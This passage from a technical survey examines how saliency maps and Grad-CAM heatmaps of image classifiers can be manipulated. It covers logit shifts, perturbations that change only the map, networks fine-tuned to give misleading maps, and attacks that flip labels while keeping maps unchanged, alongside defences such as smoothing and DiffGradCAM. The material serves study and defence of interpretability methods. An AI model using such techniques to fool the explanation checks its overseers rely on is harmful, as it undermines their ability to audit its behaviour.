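Their observation that different attacks produce different Grad-CAM heatmaps doesn't depend on guided back-propagation, but the heatmaps may differ because the attacks led to different target classes.

Kotyan and Vargas also used guided back-propagation for their saliency maps, but image recovery explains these maps less well, so they evidently responded to more than the picture. Image recovery could explain why the maps highlight a changed pixel, since a pixel with an extreme colour forms an edge. But the pixel would then stand out in every class's map, and Kotyan and Vargas found that the true class's map hardly changed. Image recovery also predicts little change under PGD, as with the panda, whereas their maps spread out.

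One possible reason is that their formulas start from a probability, which gives "cat" and "dog" opposite gradients if no other class is likely. Guided back-propagation keeps only positive signals, so the two maps would start from entirely different channels at a ReLU just below the pooling layer. Another possible reason is that their network was a ResNet, while Nie and colleagues' explanation for trained networks relies on VGG's large fully connected layer.

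The saliency maps are a poor basis for the claim that perturbations divert the network's attention. To test how much each map depends on the class, a researcher could scramble the weights in the ResNet's last layer and recompute the guided maps. If the changed pixel stays bright, its brightness doesn't depend on what the network has learned about cats and dogs.

Their main findings about PGD are that the true class's heatmap broke up and the wrong class's heatmap came to resemble the clean image's. These findings are more secure because they come from Grad-CAM. The heatmaps were taken from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, so the error from averaging gradients doesn't arise. It is still uncertain whether each heatmap cell describes the pixels beneath it, and how much of the change comes from using probabilities.

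Amirian and colleagues' detector also uses guided back-propagation, but image recovery is less of a problem for it. A detector only needs a measurable difference between clean and attacked images, even if the map explains nothing about the label.

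## Different maps for the same prediction

A map can pass the tests in the previous section and still change while every prediction stays the same. Switching to another method is enough to change it, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The map can also change under a single method if the logits, the image or the weights change without changing the label.

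### Adding the same amount to every logit

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount $s$ to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^s$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+s}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+s}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

The amount can differ from image to image. In the two-channel network, the ear and snout weights are 2 and −1 for "cat" and −1 and 2 for "dog". Suppose someone adds 3 to the snout weight of both classes. Both logits then rise by three times the average snout response, so every probability stays the same on every image. On the clean photograph, the logits go from 1.5 and 0 to 3 and 1.5, and "cat" still gets 82%. But the cat map changes:

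$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The carpet counts against "cat" in the original network and for it in the new one. Both maps are correct, because each averages to its own network's cat logit. In the new network, a snout raises the cat logit, but it raises the dog logit more.

The shift also changes what an attack seems to do. Attack 1 from the earlier example lowers the ear response to 2 and raises the snout response on the carpet to 4. The table lists the maps' top-left and bottom-right values.

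| Map | Clean image | Attack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, original weights | 8, −2 | 4, −4 |
| Cat, shifted weights | 8, 4 | 4, 8 |
| Cat minus dog, either network | 12, −6 | 6, −12 |

The peak of the cat map stays on the ears with the original weights but moves to the carpet with the shifted weights. Two researchers who both kept "cat" as the target class could report opposite results for networks that make the same prediction for every image. Their attacked images would be the same, because the shift cancels out of the attacker's loss gradient too.

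Ordinary training probably doesn't produce a large shift of this kind. When plain gradient descent updates the last layer, the changes to each channel's weights sum to zero over the classes, so the average of those weights stays at its small starting value unless weight decay shrinks it further. Someone who wants to mislead can still add a shift.

### Explaining a difference between logits

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, remove the shift by changing the score that Grad-CAM explains. They replace the target class's logit with its lead over the other classes:

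$$\Delta_c = z_c - r_c$$

The rest of Grad-CAM stays the same. For $r_c$ they try the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, and a smooth compromise between the two, $\log\big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}e^{z_j}\big)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. A shift common to all logits raises $z_c$ and $r_c$ equally, so it cancels in all three versions. With only two classes, all three give the cat-minus-dog map in the table.

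In the smooth version, $\Delta_c$ equals the log-odds of the class, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, up to a constant. A map computed from the probability fades when the network is confident, but one computed from this $\Delta_c$ doesn't, because the gradient of $\Delta_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c(1-p_c)$.

On four ordinary ImageNet networks, the mean version gave almost the same maps as Grad-CAM. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference was below 0.001, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for the version that uses the largest rival. The maps probably match for the same reason that the shift is small in ordinary networks. If each channel's weights average to about zero over the classes, subtracting the mean of the other logits only multiplies the map by a constant. In that case, the mean version protects against manipulation but reveals little new about a network that has not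 been manipulated.

None of the versions is ideal for comparing a clean image with its attacked copy. If an attack on a CIFAR-10 cat image raises the dog logit by 3, the mean-based score for cat falls by only 0.33, because it averages dog with eight other classes. The largest-rival version might compare cat with frog before the attack and with dog after it. Mapping the cat logit minus the dog logit for both images avoids both problems.

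### Perturbations that change only the map

Ghorbani and colleagues perturbed images in ways that changed the saliency maps but not the predicted labels. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, but did not test CAM or Grad-CAM.

On ImageNet photographs, the perturbations disturbed the maps far more than random noise did, while the network's confidence hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, with a small network that had 73% accuracy, they also disturbed the maps more than noise did, but less than on ImageNet. Integrated gradients were the most stable of the three methods on both datasets.

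Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the saliency map of a cat. In another, the map displayed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. They tested each method on 100 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the network's output typically changed by only about 0.001.

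They tested six methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided back-propagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution. They again left out Grad-CAM. LRP divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels, and pattern attribution weights the backward pass with patterns learned from data. For CIFAR-10, they cover only LRP and show two example images, so the evidence there is thin.

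A barely visible change to a dog photograph can turn its guided back-propagation map into a cat's. This is surprising because the theory of image recovery suggests that the guided map is mostly a copy of the image. The map must therefore depend on more than what a viewer can see in the picture.

### Why the map is less stable than the score

A saliency map can change even when the score doesn't. For example, if a logit equals the larger of two inputs, as in max pooling, inputs of 1.01 and 1.00 give a logit of 1.01 and a gradient of (1, 0). Inputs of 1.00 and 1.01 give the same logit, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 therefore moves the whole map from one pixel to the other.

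All inputs with a logit of 1.01 lie on a line with a sharp corner. The gradient is perpendicular to this line, so it turns abruptly at the corner even though the logit stays the same. In a ReLU network with thousands of inputs, the surfaces of constant output have a great many such corners.

Dombrowski and colleagues make this precise for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

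$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(a) = \frac1\beta\log\left(1+e^{\beta a}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ makes softplus almost identical to a ReLU, and a small $\beta$ rounds the corners. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two nearby images with the same output. Under mild conditions,

$$\|n(x)-n(x')\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x') \le \beta C\,d(x,x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface of constant output, $d$ is the distance between the images along that surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The bound limits how far the map can turn in a smooth network. For a ReLU network, $\beta$ goes to infinity and the bound no longer limits anything. The theorem therefore allows large changes, but only the experiments show that they occur.

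Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the instability of the maps to the number of inputs. They analyse a score $g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a curved function, and find that the effect of a small perturbation on the gradient can grow with the number of pixels. This agrees with their finding that the small CIFAR images had more stable maps. But the gradient of such a score always points along $w$, so a perturbation can only make the whole map stronger or weaker, and scaling the map removes that change. Explaining why the *pattern* changes requires a network with at least two hidden units that respond to different things.

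For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they compared the direction that changes the map most with the direction that changes the score most, and described the two as orthogonal. Unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are typically within a degree or two of a right angle, so this result isn't evidence of any special arrangement. It does mean that a perturbation can change the map with little effect on the score, or the reverse.

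They add that the map is still accurate. In the two-input example, each gradient correctly describes how the logit would respond to a further small change at that point. It would be a mistake to infer from the new map that the network had reached its decision differently.

### Smoothing and what it costs

The bound suggests smoothing the network when computing the map. For this step only, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the classifier's ReLUs with softplus, with $\beta$ around 1. In the two-input example, the gradients go from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the map hardly changes. On manipulated photographs, smoothing restored the original map for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but with much less success.

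SmoothGrad gave similar protection. For a network with a single ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging gradients over suitable noise is the same as replacing the ReLU with softplus. Softplus takes less compute because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

The other drawback is that the map now describes a smoothed network. In the example, it splits the credit almost equally between two inputs, although the real logit responds to only one of them at a time. With $\beta = 1$, softplus also returns 0.69 for an input of 0, where a ReLU returns 0. These differences can add up over many layers, so it is worth checking that the smoothed network still gives the attacked image its wrong label.

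### Networks trained to give misleading maps

A developer can also retrain the network instead of altering the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading maps. The table shows how often this succeeded for Grad-CAM on 10,000 validation images, with the network's accuracy in brackets. They set their own thresholds for success. For the last row, the heatmap's centre had to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal.

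| Aim of the fine-tuning | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – (72.4%) | – (76.1%) | – (74.4%) |
| Highlight the image's border | 89.2% (71.5%) | 97.3% (74.2%) | 81.8% (73.7%) |
| Dim the brightest regions | 96.0% (72.1%) | 99.9% (74.7%) | 98.3% (73.1%) |
| Move the heatmap's centre | 81.0% (70.6%) | 67.3% (74.7%) | 72.7% (72.4%) |

Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points after fine-tuning. The misleading maps appeared on validation images not used in the fine-tuning, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image. Grad-CAM had passed the weight-scrambling test, so passing that test doesn't prevent a dishonest developer from making a method's maps misleading.

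Swapping the maps of two classes was harder. On pictures that combined an elephant and a fire truck, the fine-tuned ResNet50 produced the elephant's heatmap for the fire truck class in 87.5% of cases and the fire truck's heatmap for the elephant class in 76.0%. Hardly any swaps succeeded on DenseNet121.

The fine-tuning might have changed what the networks depend on, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this on one DenseNet121 by disturbing pixels in the order a map ranked them. The original network's map identified pixels that mattered about equally to both networks. The fine-tuned network's map did worse than a random order, even when tested on the fine-tuned network. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network's map was misleading, though the test covers only one of the manipulations.

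Fine-tuning a network to manipulate its Grad-CAM maps often left its LRP maps nearly unchanged, so someone checking a suspicious network can use a second method to expose the manipulation. SmoothGrad maps were also harder to manipulate, since doing so convincingly on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10%. Adversarial training did not prevent manipulation, as Heo and colleagues could also alter the heatmaps of an adversarially trained ResNet50.

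The logit shift could make Grad-CAM heatmaps misleading. Suppose one channel responds to the border of every image and has the same large weight for every class. It raises all logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities, but it highlights the border in every class's heatmap.

Another weakness of plain gradient maps is that a network's outputs on realistic images do not fully determine its gradient. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows this using a theorem from geometry. For example, if a corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every photograph, adding five times its value to the cat logit changes none of the predictions on those photographs. But it adds 5 to the pixel's gradient and probably makes the pixel the brightest point in the map.

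An attacker, however, can use unrealistic images. Brightening the corner pixel would raise the cat logit, so the map correctly shows a weakness to attack, even though the pixel has no effect on ordinary images.

### How well does DiffGradCAM resist?

Piland and colleagues tested their method against networks trained to highlight the image's border, using target maps called salience-hoax activation maps (SHAMs). Unlike Heo and colleagues, they made the target about as spread out as the maps of networks trained with human annotations, to make the deception more realistic. The target covers 28 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 grid.

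In a task with seven classes of real and fake iris images, networks trained on SHAMs scored 0.977, and networks trained on maps drawn by people scored 0.972. The paper calls this score both accuracy and AUROC, which are different measures. Either way, training on false explanations didn't hurt performance. The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the border, while the DiffGradCAM heatmaps still highlighted relevant features.

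They also fine-tuned four ImageNet networks on SHAMs for one epoch. The table shows how much each method's maps changed on 5,000 images, measured by mean squared difference. Lower values mean more resistance.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
| DiffGradCAM (mean) | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
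| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

DiffGradCAM's maps changed much less than Grad-CAM's on three of the networks, but slightly more on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ did about as well on those three without using logit differences, so cancelling the shift can't be the only way to get a low score. A low score also doesn't mean that a map is good, since a method that always produced the same map would score 0.

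Small differences in the table are unreliable. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should give identical maps after scaling, yet their scores are 0.232 and 0.217. The programs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the layer they used. The gap between Grad-CAM and DiffGradCAM is far larger than this 0.015 discrepancy on ResNet-50, but smaller than it on ConvNeXt.

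The paper also doesn't report testing DiffGradCAM on a network trained to mislead it. Such a network might fool it too by moving the evidence within the logit differences without changing their averages.

### A new label with the old map

Conversely, an attack can change the label and keep the map. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduces such an attack and tests it on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack produced the chosen wrong label in at least 96% of attempts, about as often as ordinary PGD.

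The paper tests four kinds of map: plain gradients, CAM, MASK and RTS. MASK looks for a small part of the image whose replacement sharply lowers the prediction's score, and RTS trains a second network to produce the map. The table shows the average distance per pixel between the maps for clean and adversarial images on ResNet-50.

| Map | Ordinary PGD | Attack that preserves this map | Attack that preserves CAM |
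|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The preserved maps looked almost the same as the clean ones. Plain gradients were the hardest to preserve, probably because the attack uses the same gradients to change the label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack on one kind of map rarely carries over to another. They suggest using several kinds together, but warn that an attacker could target all the maps at once. The last column only partly supports the conclusion about carrying over, since preserving CAM also kept the MASK and RTS maps closer to the clean ones than PGD did.

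Attack 2 in the two-channel example also changes the label but leaves the predicted-class heatmap on the cat's ears.

Zhang and colleagues could also choose the target map freely. When they aimed for a bright patch at a random place, the CAM maps ended up at a distance of 0.04 from the target map and 0.50 from the clean one. The label changed in these tests too, so the tests don't show that a perturbation can move a CAM without changing the label. But global average pooling ignores position, so moving a response to another cell changes the CAM without changing any logit. Their tests used ImageNet photographs and skin lesion images, not CIFAR-10.

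A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools a network on most images. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary universal perturbations visibly change CAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps. They then trained a generator to produce universal perturbations that also keep the heatmaps close to the originals, and report that it worked on three datasets.

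Heatmaps can therefore mislead anyone who checks them for signs of attack. Random noise, a map-only perturbation or a manipulated network may produce an odd heatmap even though the label is right, and an attacked image with the wrong label may still have a normal one. Detectors that rely on maps have the same problem. Amirian and colleagues, for example, tested theirs only on attacks that were not designed to preserve the map.

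An attack that preserves the map may still be detectable in other ways. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing the predictions before and after smoothing the image detected more than 97% of both ordinary and map-preserving attacks. When they also adapted the attack to evade this detector, the detection rate fell to 16.5% or less. After they retrained RTS on map-preserving attacks, its maps for attacked images again differed clearly from those for clean ones.

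A researcher who has the clean image can compare its unscaled cat-minus-dog CAM with that of the adversarial image. The average of this map is the cat score minus the dog score, apart from any difference in bias, so the map has to change when the label flips from "cat" to "dog". Under attack 2, its top-left value falls from 12 to −6, although the two predicted-class heatmaps look the same.
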